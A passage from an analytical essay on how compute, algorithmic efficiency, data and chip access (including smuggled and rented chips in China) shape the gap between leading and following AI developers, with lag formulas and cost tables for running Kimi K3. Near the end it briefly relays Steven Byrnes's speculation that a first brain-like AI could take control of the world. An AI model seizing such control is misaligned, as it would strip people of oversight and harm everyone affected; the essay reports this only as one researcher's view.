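The result also depends on using one value of β_c for models of every size. When Mertens and colleagues used only the 61 larger models from major developers, β_c was 0.47. With that value, 5,000 times as much compute adds 1.7 to the log-odds, about two thirds of the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. The same estimates imply that shared progress was worth a factor of about 50, much more than 7.5. Sixty-one models are too few to be sure, but compute's share of the improvement at the frontier could easily be lower than 80 per cent.

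The "secret sauce" also includes some distillation, because Mertens and colleagues count a developer's teacher models and datasets as part of its own methods. Microsoft, whose estimated factor is 60.5, trained its small Phi models largely on text written by OpenAI's models. Nvidia's Minitron 4B, another example, is the smallest model from a major developer to score 15 per cent, and its recorded compute is one-fiftieth that of the first model to reach that level. Nvidia made it by cutting down a model with 15 billion weights and retraining the result on 94 billion tokens, with the original as teacher. The recorded compute covers only this retraining, so the study apparently left out the larger model's pretraining, as Lenovo's comparison did.

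The study's estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are so imprecise that these companies could be no more efficient than small developers, or far more efficient. The study therefore provides little evidence about the secrets that matter most for the argument about diffusion.

Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. When they included them, the estimated contribution of scale to progress at the frontier fell, though scale was still the largest factor. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. An updated R1 still caught up with o1 within nine months, so a new idea can apparently make up for a tenfold difference in compute for a while.

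The study's only other benchmark was MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. On that benchmark, compute's share at the frontier was about 74 per cent, and shared progress was worth a factor of 11. Neither test involves the long tasks that agents now carry out. The study is good evidence that compute was the largest single influence on the best models until early 2025, but its percentages shouldn't be applied to the models of late 2026.

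### How large the gap is

Anthropic has a tenfold lead over MiniMax and Zhipu AI in spending on compute, and OpenAI's lead is even larger, according to Epoch AI. Comparisons between countries give different results depending on whether chips are counted by location or by owner.

| What is counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute installed since 2022, by country (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 72% | About 10%, including chips made in China |
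| High-end AI compute (Federal Reserve, October 2025) | 74% | 14% |
| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 71%, held by five companies | Just over 5%, without smuggled chips |

Just Security cites the Federal Reserve's figures. The five companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, according to Epoch AI. The Chinese ownership figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so a developer can have a lot of compute without owning much of it.

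Chinese developers get round the shortage by using smuggled, rented and domestic chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025 (90 per cent interval 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's total. Court cases and press investigations account for almost 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. Epoch AI got a similar total from the number of black-market dealers in China and how much each sells. Trade records are also consistent with smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

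Rented chips may matter more for the best models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, accessed remotely. Huxiu cites an October estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that Chinese companies would have access to about 1.05 million H100e abroad by the end of 2026, with three quarters of that capacity in Southeast Asia.

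A rough sum shows how much these channels add.

| Source of compute for Chinese companies | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic chips, to the end of 2025 | 1.2 |
| Smuggled chips, to the end of 2025 | 0.66 |
| Huawei's production in 2026 | 0.88 |
| Rented abroad, end of 2026 | 1.05 |
| Total | 3.8 |

Smuggled and rented chips nearly double the compute Chinese companies would otherwise have. The total is still only about a sixth of what Nvidia alone will ship in 2026. It leaves out chips smuggled in 2026 and those from smaller Chinese makers, but these would have to add an enormous amount to change the comparison. Legal imports now add little. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has told investors it is "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market.

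ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two other estimates. One analyst counted chips, including smuggled and rented ones, and got 2.7 million H100e. A colleague added up the work that Chinese companies do with AI and got 2.8 million. The agreement is weak confirmation, because the colleague already knew the first figure and admits to a lot of guesswork.

As with rented models, someone else can cut off access to rented chips. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for data centres that provide significant compute to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese companies had expected something like this, and a week earlier AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) described them trying to rent as much as they could abroad. Yicai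 Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that Nvidia has since suspended shipments to partners in Southeast Asia. Huxiu also relays reports that Tencent lost a $7 billion lease on about 100,000 chips after American officials raised concerns with the owner, Oracle.

If Chinese companies lost all their rented capacity, the total above would fall by a little over a quarter. Frontier training would lose a larger share, because Alibaba and ByteDance seem to use rented capacity for it. But the companies would keep the models they had already trained on rented chips.

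### Running a model the size of Kimi K3

Anyone can download K3's 2.8 trillion weights, but running the model requires keeping all of them in fast memory, even if it uses only a few for each token, as R1 does. The space they take up depends on how precisely the computer stores each one. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory and costs roughly $40,000, and servers usually contain eight of these chips.

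| Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | B300 chips needed | Servers of eight | Price of the chips in those servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 terabytes | 20 | 3 | $960,000 |
| 8 | 2.8 terabytes | 10 | 2 | $640,000 |
| 4 | 1.4 terabytes | 5 | 1 | $320,000 |

Even at 4 bits, the model doesn't fit on a server with eight of Nvidia's slightly older B200 chips, as The Decoder notes. The server has 1,440 gigabytes of memory, so the weights would leave only 40 gigabytes for everything else, including the text of every conversation in progress. The B300 server would have about 900 gigabytes left.

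Paying for this whole server makes sense only for heavy users, because the chips cost the same even when they are idle. If an organisation rents eight B300s for $5 an hour each, it pays $960 a day. At 100 tasks a day, each task costs $9.60, compared with $0.94 through a commercial service. The organisation would need to run about 1,000 tasks a day to break even.

A cloud company that already has B300s can use the free weights to start selling access to K3 within days. A university department with three older servers, each containing eight H100s, could also fit the 4-bit version in memory. A criminal group could do the same with a few thousand dollars' worth of rented chips, and nobody at Moonshot would see what it did with the model. An ordinary laptop has about one per cent of the necessary memory.

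Chinese users are better placed to run K3 than you would expect from the gap in chip production. Producing text one token at a time depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, has half the memory of a B300 and reads it at half the speed, and Epoch AI guesses that it costs about half as much. Sixteen of them would therefore match eight B300s on memory, reading speed and price, but with less than a third of the calculating speed. They will be hard to get because Huawei will make only about 320,000 in 2026, and most of those will be a version with less memory.

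Retraining all of K3's weights takes much more hardware than running it. The standard method needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 45 terabytes in total, which requires at least 156 B300s costing over $6 million. Other methods need less hardware because they leave the original weights unchanged and train a small number of extra ones, so an organisation that can run K3 can probably adapt it to a narrow purpose.

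People without the hardware can pay a company to run K3 for them. This gives them the same kind of access as customers of a closed model, except that if one host closes their account, they can go to another that has downloaded the same weights.

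## Why falling costs spread old capabilities and may not close the gap

A follower that waits can reach an old capability for far less than the leader paid. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that correctly labelled 93 per cent of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test. By 2021 it cost $5, according to Pilz and colleagues. The price fell by a factor of almost four each year, without any developer having to give away its weights. But the leader can buy the same cheaper chips and use the same better methods, so waiting may not bring the follower any closer to the leader.

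### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe training in two steps. A developer spends i dollars on compute. The price of hardware, f_h, determines how many operations the money buys, and the quality of the training methods, f_a, determines the performance p that those operations produce:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time. The access effect is the yearly fall in the investment i needed to reach a fixed performance p, and the performance effect is the yearly rise in the performance p achievable with a fixed investment i.

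Suppose efficiency triples every year and a capability appears at 100 units of effective compute. A large developer starts with 60 units and a small one with 6. The large developer has the capability after one year, when it reaches 180 units. The small one has it after three years, when it reaches 162. By then the large developer has 1,620 units, still ten times as many, and may have found several capabilities that the small one lacks.

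This example assumes that every developer keeps its spending constant, gets each improvement at once, and uses only models it trained itself. Pilz and colleagues start with these simplifications and later relax them. In practice, the leaders have increased their spending faster than others and keep some methods secret, which widens the gap, while open-weight models narrow it.

The leader's advantage also depends on more compute still being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and nobody gains much from a better one. When a leader reaches such a ceiling, the performance effect almost stops for the leader but continues for everyone below it.

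Some improvements do not help leaders and followers equally. Epoch AI expects DeepSeek's changes to V3's architecture to work at larger scales too, so leaders can also benefit from them. Distillation, by contrast, mostly has an access effect. Other methods favour developers with more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 in small training runs. These innovations could account for less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency at that scale, although earlier research had estimated a 22,000-fold gain.

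Much of the difference seems to come from methods that save more compute in larger runs. Replacing an older type of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 at 10¹⁵ operations and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. A developer with little compute would therefore gain less from the same discovery. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, a tiny fraction of a frontier run, so the pattern may not hold in much larger runs.

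### A formula for the lag

Suppose the leader reaches a capability with C operations. The compute needed for that capability then falls by a factor a each year, so after t years it takes C/aᵗ. A follower starts with C/r operations and has g times as much each year, which gives it (C/r) × gᵗ. It reaches the capability when the two amounts are equal:

(a × g)ᵗ = r, so t = ln r / (ln a + ln g)

With a tenth of the leader's compute (r = 10) and a = 3, the follower is about 25 months behind if its compute is constant. The lag is 19 months if its spending is constant and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, and about 11 months if its compute grows fourfold a year. With a hundredth of the leader's compute, each lag is twice as long.

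The formula leaves out the time for the training run, and it assumes that the follower learns of improvements immediately. If it learns of them d years late, the lag becomes

t = (ln r + d × ln a) / (ln a + ln g)

When a is 3 and the follower's compute grows fourfold a year, learning new methods six months late adds less than three months to the lag, because the extra chips make up for some of the missing knowledge. For a follower with constant compute, the same delay adds the full six months. Secrecy therefore delays followers most when they can't get more chips.

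The leader's growth determines r for the next capability, although it isn't in the formula. If the leader and the follower grow at the same rate, r stays at 10. Every new capability then reaches the follower after the same lag, and the follower never catches up. If the leader grows fourfold in a year and the follower doesn't grow, r rises to 40. The follower will then take 3.4 years, instead of 2.1, to match a capability the leader has just reached.

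There are therefore two valid ways to measure how far behind a follower is. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, and the forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. The blogger scaling01 uses these terms in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and notes that published figures usually give the backward-looking gap. In the example where only the leader's compute grows, the backward-looking gap is 11 months and the forward-looking gap is 2.1 years.

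### Current values of a and g

Estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency range from less than 2-fold to about 60-fold, partly because researchers measure different things. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gets 1.6-fold for models of a fixed size trained on a fixed amount of data. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gets about 3-fold from the falling price of running open models at a given benchmark score, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates, one for running models and three for training them, and gets 2.5-fold.

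Estimates for training alone tend to be higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much compute a given step on the scale requires. Their central estimate of *a* is 6, but the plausible range is 1 to 50.

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, gives a best guess that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. This estimate includes gains from post-training, which earlier estimates mostly missed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks the least compute any model has so far needed to reach each level of capability.

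Gundlach's estimate of 1.6 is too low for the lag formula because a follower can also use better data, which Epoch AI suspects accounts for most of the progress. The highest estimates depend on trend lines through only a few models. A value between 3 and 10 seems most reasonable, though the evidence doesn't exclude values outside that range.

The best figures for g describe the leaders. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Total AI compute capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, so a follower that kept the same share of the world's chips would have a g of 2.6. The table shows the lag in months for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute.

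| Yearly fall in the compute needed (a) | Follower's compute is constant | Follower keeps its share of world compute (g = 2.6) | Follower grows as fast as Anthropic's spending (g = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 59 | 19 | 15 |
| 3 | 25 | 13 | 11 |
| 6 | 15 | 10 | 9 |
| 10 | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| 60 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

The disputed value of *a* matters a lot for a follower that can't get more chips, but much less for one whose compute is growing quickly.

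No leader can outgrow the world's chip supply forever. If a developer with a tenth of all AI compute increased its compute fourfold a year while the world total grew 2.6-fold, it would hold the entire total in a little over five years. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other uses, so the leaders have some room to increase their share. Once they can't increase it further, r can grow only if the followers lose share to somebody other than the leaders.

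### The case for convergence

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that a large advantage in compute will eventually matter very little. By "meek" models they mean those that developers train or run on a small budget. Their argument starts from the loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next token. For a well-designed training run with C operations, the loss is roughly

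L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Text is partly unpredictable, so no amount of compute can bring a language model's loss below 1.7. Halving the part of the loss above 1.7 takes almost 90 times as much compute.

Gundlach and colleagues imagine two developers that each spend $1,000 on a model. One goes on spending $1,000 a year, while the other increases its budget 3.6-fold every year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. After t years the difference in loss is

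gap = 1070 × {[(1.4 × 2.8)ᵗ × C₀]^(−0.155) − [(1.4 × 2.8 × 3.6)ᵗ × C₀]^(−0.155)}

Here C₀ is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, about 10²⁰ operations. These numbers give the following results.

| Year | Leader's budget as a multiple of the meek developer's | Years the meek developer is behind | Gap in loss | Tokens an ideal observer needs to tell which model predicts better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
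| 3.3 | 70 | 1.6 | 0.20 | 13 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 4.8 | 0.09 | 30 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 9.6 | 0.01 | 220 |

The gap in loss peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the meek developer's lag in years keeps growing. By year 20 the leader would be spending $110 trillion, roughly the world's annual output. That is unrealistic as a forecast, but it strengthens the argument, because the two models would converge even if the leader had impossibly large resources. The timing is less certain, because with an older estimate of how loss depends on compute, the gap grows for nine or ten years before it shrinks.

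People who only want to run a model would catch up sooner. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year. When running costs fall tenfold, a user with a fixed budget can run a model ten times as large, which a developer would normally train with a hundred times as much compute. The user can soon afford to run the best model available.

Pilz and colleagues could accept all of this arithmetic, since they also list diminishing returns among the factors that can reduce a lead. The two papers differ over whether the benefit from compute levels off. If capability rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute, a tenfold compute advantage gives the same capability lead at the frontier in 2030 as in 2020, but if capability has a ceiling, the lead from any compute advantage eventually shrinks to nothing.

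*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, proves that two developers whose compute grows at different exponential rates will converge on every measure that has an upper limit. On a measure with no upper limit, they converge only if the measure grows more slowly than ln(ln C), where C is compute. That is extremely slow, since raising C from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ only raises ln(ln C) from 3.8 to 4.5.

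Ho and colleagues' scale of capability has no upper limit, and within each Llama family capability rose roughly in proportion to ln C. Ten times the compute adds 0.39 points, about the difference between OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5. The frontier has been advancing by 0.55 points a year, so a tenfold compute advantage corresponds to about eight months of progress, or six to ten months across the three Llama estimates. This calculation doesn't require a value for a, but it assumes that the relationship found in Llama models also holds for much larger ones.

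### When equal scores hide unequal usefulness

Most benchmarks cap scores at 100 per cent, so two models' scores on any one of them must converge if both keep improving. Whether the models are then equally useful depends on what people want from them.

Suppose one model gets 99 per cent of the steps in a task right and another gets 99.75 per cent. On a test of single steps, hardly anyone would notice the difference. But if a task takes 100 steps and every step has to be right, the first model succeeds 37 per cent of the time and the second 78 per cent. The longest task that each can complete half the time is

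n = ln 0.5 / ln(share of steps it gets right)

which comes to 69 steps for the first model and 277 for the second. Three quarters of a percentage point make the difference between a job of one length and a job four times as long. By Ho and colleagues' conversion from capability to task length, ten times the compute buys an improvement of about this size.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the same point with two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's code every few hours and only wants fewer mistakes between checks. A meek model will eventually be good enough for this engineer, because mistakes can't fall below zero. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project, so the leader's model may always be better for that engineer.

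They base a projection on tests by METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, in terms of the time a skilled person would need. The leader and a developer with a fixed budget start level in March 2023, and the length of task the leader's model can complete half the time doubles every seven months. Their published constants give these values:

| | Start of 2027 | Start of 2033 |
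|---|---|---|
| Task length at 50 per cent success, leader | 9 hours | 11,200 hours |
| Task length at 50 per cent success, fixed budget | 1.2 hours | 59 hours |
| Success on one-hour tasks, leader | 87% | 99.97% |
| Success on one-hour tasks, fixed budget | 53% | 97% |

The gap almost disappears on one-hour tasks, but the leader's model can handle projects that would take a person more than five years, while the other can manage about a week and a half of work. Fogelson and colleagues call this a stylised estimate, not a forecast. Tadepalli reports that the length of tasks models can complete in METR's tests has doubled faster than this estimate assumes, every 131 days since 2023.

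Competition can also make a tiny advantage valuable. Pilz and colleagues mention stock trading, where being slightly faster than everyone else can be worth a fortune, and lawsuits, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In chess, a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so a supercomputer is useful only for beating other chess programs.

Some dangerous uses only require a model to reach a fixed level of capability. If a model can guide a novice through making a weapon, it makes little difference that a better one exists. The danger depends on when followers reach that level, so the lag formula applies even if the leader is far ahead by then. Attacks on computer networks depend more on relative capability, because the defenders may have the better model.

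### Both arguments since 2023

Falling costs have spread old capabilities much as Pilz and colleagues expected. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat the largest Llama 3 model with about a tenth of the compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although both took the same amount of compute to train.

All the models at the frontier since 2023 have been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI. With r = 10, a = 3 and g = 4, the formula gives a lag of 11 months. It would give seven if a were about 13, or if a stayed at 3 and distillation made the followers' compute 2.3 times as effective. The measured lag therefore doesn't show how fast efficiency is improving or how much distillation contributes, especially since r differs among Chinese developers.

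The leading AI developers have behaved as if the returns to compute will last. After DeepSeek released R1, Epoch AI predicted that cheaper training would increase demand for chips, because better methods make large training runs more rewarding. Many commentators expected demand to fall. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. This spending proves only that investors expect a return. Spending on a technology can shrink relative to the economy even while the technology improves. This happened with computers in the US after spending on them reached about 1 per cent of output in 2000, probably because most people who wanted a computer had one.

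The evidence for convergence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models with those costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, and found that the cheaper models were catching up remarkably fast on MMLU-Pro. When they compared small models with the best ones, the gap seemed constant or growing. They called the data inconclusive. A model's price is also a poor guide to who can train one like it, because a company with a huge budget may be the one selling a cheap model.

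A more serious problem, which they acknowledge, is that their argument assumes models all learn from the same kind of human text, so that each has less and less left to learn. Reinforcement learning doesn't fit that assumption, and nobody knows what its limit is. Ho and colleagues found that progress at the frontier almost doubled in speed from about April 2024, shortly before the first reasoning models came out.

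The cycle of breakthrough and imitation that Cloutier and colleagues describe has so far run through three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. The convergence argument may therefore hold within each era but not across eras, if the leaders keep finding new kinds of training before the followers finish copying the old ones.

Kimi K3 shows how much the apparent gap depends on the measure. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later K3 rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out. Amodei may still have been right, since those benchmarks don't measure how well a model breaks into a defended network. Missing unusual cases, as Brand saw K3's code do, would also barely lower a model's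 score on a short test but could ruin a long task.

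## Whether new ideas themselves depend on compute

The lag formula treats better methods and more chips as independent, with a separate number for each. But a developer with many chips may get more out of each new method, and may also find more new methods because it can run more experiments. If so, a developer short of chips would also have fewer ideas of its own. Anyone could still copy a published method, but a developer with little compute would gain less from it.

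### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call an advance compute-independent if it helps models of any size and compute-dependent if it helps only large ones. A compute-dependent advance saves a lot of compute in a large model but does little for a small one, or makes it worse. A gain of 2 means that the new method needs half the compute to perform as well as the old one.

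From published results, they estimate a gain of 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture of experts, which uses only some parts of the network for each token. They class both as compute-dependent. Rotary embeddings (which record word order) and layer normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range) are compute-independent, and each has an estimated gain of only about 1.7.

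Sanderson and colleagues then tried several advances on two small versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3. They trained each model for 50,000 steps and compared it with an unmodified model.

| Advance | Class | Gain with 50 million weights | Gain with 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
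| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two kinds of attention use fewer computing resources to relate each token to earlier ones, and FlashAttention does the usual calculation faster. As expected, the compute-dependent advances did less harm in the larger model, but they never produced a gain. The supposedly independent ones lost about half their combined gain when the model roughly doubled in size. The results also contain an error. Sparse attention ended with a lower loss than the unmodified larger model, so its gain should have been above 1. The classification is therefore based mainly on the published results, and the two model sizes are too close to test it.

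Gundlach and colleagues have better evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained LSTMs (the type of network that preceded the transformer), early transformers and modern transformers at many sizes, up to 29 million weights. The two kinds of transformer improved with extra compute at almost the same rate, so the later refinements, which included normalisation and rotary embeddings, helped about equally at every size. The LSTMs improved more slowly, so the transformer's advantage over them grew with scale.

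A little algebra shows why the rate matters. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls as C^(−s) with the old method and as C^(−s′) with the new one, where C is compute. Setting the two losses equal gives

gain = constant × C^(s′/s − 1)

If the rates are equal, the exponent is zero and every developer gets the same gain. If the new method's rate is 20 per cent higher, each tenfold increase in a developer's compute multiplies the gain from the same published paper by 10^0.2, or about 1.6.

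Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their measurements to training runs of 1.3 × 10²² operations, the trend for notable models in 2023, though the top models used more. At that scale, replacing the LSTM with the transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. DeepMind's 2022 finding that developers should use smaller models and more text saves another factor of 3.7, and everything else the researchers could account for saves 2.6. Together these changes save a factor of about 3,360, and the first two make up 88 per cent of that on a logarithmic scale. Much of what looked like a steady stream of discoveries may therefore have come from developers scaling up two ideas that were already known. In runs of 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better methods may have saved only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to cheaper hardware.

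The apparent speed of progress also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers with mixture of experts becomes 63 per cent more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold, which means no progress by that measure. Followers already use transformers, so only improvements on the transformer reduce the compute they need for a given capability.

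These results depend on extrapolating from small experiments to runs ten thousand times as large. Few people have tried to scale up LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might shrink the transformer's lead. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. The direction of the result is more believable than the figure of 352.

### How much compute it takes to find an idea

An idea that helps only at scale may still take little compute to find. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that the experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 could now repeat them in about a day.

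Barnett catalogued 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in pretraining Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors, and used the original papers to estimate how many operations each innovation's experiments took and how fast the hardware was. About half of the innovations would still have been possible if experiments had been limited to the number of operations used to train GPT-2. About half would also have been possible with a limit of eight H100s. Nine of the 36 needed hardly any operations, because they are faster ways to do the same calculation and can be checked with a short test. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware. The experiments for ZeRO, a method of dividing a model among many chips, used the equivalent of 50 H100s.

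Barnett infers from this that American chip controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which already have enough hardware for this kind of research. But the number of operations an innovation requires is growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed hardly any. If the trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s. Most universities couldn't afford that, but Chinese companies have access to the equivalent of millions of H100s.

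Judging by how laboratories use their chips, research seems to take much more compute than final training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. Other researchers found similar proportions at Chinese companies, which have strong reasons to economise.

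Barnett's method leaves out much of this compute, as Barnett acknowledges. Researchers usually publish only the experiments that worked. If one idea in 50 succeeds and each test takes 10²⁰ operations, they report 10²⁰ operations but have used 5 × 10²¹. They also have to test promising ideas at larger scales. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, is cited by Epoch AI as saying that many innovations look good in small models but fail in large ones. Barnett's catalogue also omits post-training and whatever the closed laboratories keep secret. But researchers with fewer chips would presumably waste less, so laboratories now use more compute than they strictly need.

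Counting innovations also gives a trivial one the same weight as the transformer. The transformer, one of the two innovations that dominate Gundlach and colleagues' total, took little compute to find. The other corrected a mistaken balance between model size and amount of training text. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that researchers had to carry out many large training runs to notice that mistake.

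Economists have a rule of thumb for how much a shortage of experiment compute should matter. If a developer divides its budget sensibly, 1 per cent more of an input raises its research effort by that input's share of the cost. Suppose compute makes up two thirds of research spending and staff one third. Then

research effort = staff^(1/3) × experiment compute^(2/3)

A developer with the same staff as the leader but a tenth of the compute gets 0.1^(2/3), or about a fifth, of the leader's research effort. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because the rule is reliable only for small changes and nobody knows how well extra staff can replace missing compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the one attempt to measure this was inconclusive.

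Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might improve itself, doubts that experiments have to be large. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from small ones, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few developers can afford runs at the frontier. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. That many may be enough to show which ideas improve with scale, but most independent researchers have far fewer.

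Barnett is probably right that chip controls can't stop a rival from making discoveries, but a rival with a fifth of the research effort would make fewer of them and depend more on what the leaders publish. Published papers let it skip many of the failed attempts behind each result, which it would have to go through itself if the leaders stopped publishing.

### How much of the progress is better data

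Some of the progress that researchers credit to algorithms may come from better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge points out that Alibaba's Qwen 3 has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen's training data, which is larger and much more closely aimed at the skills people test. The essay offers no detailed evidence, but it suggests an experiment in which old and new designs are trained on both old and new data with the same amount of compute.

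Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest data alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe alone by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15, not the 44 that multiplying them would give. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found a combined gain of 7.9 from changes whose separate gains multiply to 21.7. Multiplying separately measured improvements is therefore likely to give an estimate that is too high.

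Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models hardly matters. Many improvements to models keep large training runs from breaking down, even though they don't save compute in small ones. Careful selection of text also matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for low-quality text. Most of the newer datasets are selected from the same web crawl, so developers can't keep improving them indefinitely.

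Byrnes used a single example to reach a similar view of data. The model nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving is the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning the software to the chips, and 8 from better data. These are rough guesses that happen to fit the total, and Byrnes has never trained a language model.

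If data is responsible for much of the progress, compute-poor developers are better off than Gundlach and colleagues' results imply. Anyone can download a well-filtered collection of text, and small models seem to gain from it at least as much as large ones. Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year before February 2026 even though training compute grew little, which better data explains more easily than scale does. But the data that developers now buy from experts is private, so to match that part of the progress, followers need money, or access to a model whose answers they can copy, more than they need chips.

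### A breakthrough that needs only a gaming card

So far, compute and ideas seem to complement each other, with compute mattering more at the frontier. A good enough idea could change that. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence, but that a different kind of AI, which learns the way the brain does, will. Byrnes guesses that training such a system from scratch to human level would take about one consumer gaming graphics card.

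The argument starts from the human brain. Humans invented farming, science and computers with the same brain design, which is compact enough to fit in the genome. Nobody understands how the cortex learns, so at least one very powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered. The hardware estimate also comes from the brain. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that the brain's 100 trillion connections hold no more than about 100 billion bits of learned information. That is about 12 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a good gaming graphics card.

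If Byrnes is right, the world would resemble the imagined one in which a secret fits on a page and runs on a laptop. Tens of thousands of actors could train the system on chips that already exist. The full capability would also arrive soon after the first signs. Byrnes expects the step from the first impressive results to superintelligence to take at most about 30 person-years of work, and thinks the researchers most likely to get there are those who now publish experiments on toy models.

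Even then, more compute would be an advantage, because somebody with a million chips could run a million copies while a hobbyist ran one. Byrnes also thinks the capability might never spread, because the first such system could take control of the world before anyone built a second.

One objection is that, with so much money at stake, somebody would already have found such an algorithm. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in profitable technologies, but gives a few examples, such as the nuclear chain reaction. The essay's premise that language models will stall is weaker, and the essay doesn't defend it. Since it was published, the tasks that language models can complete have continued to get longer.

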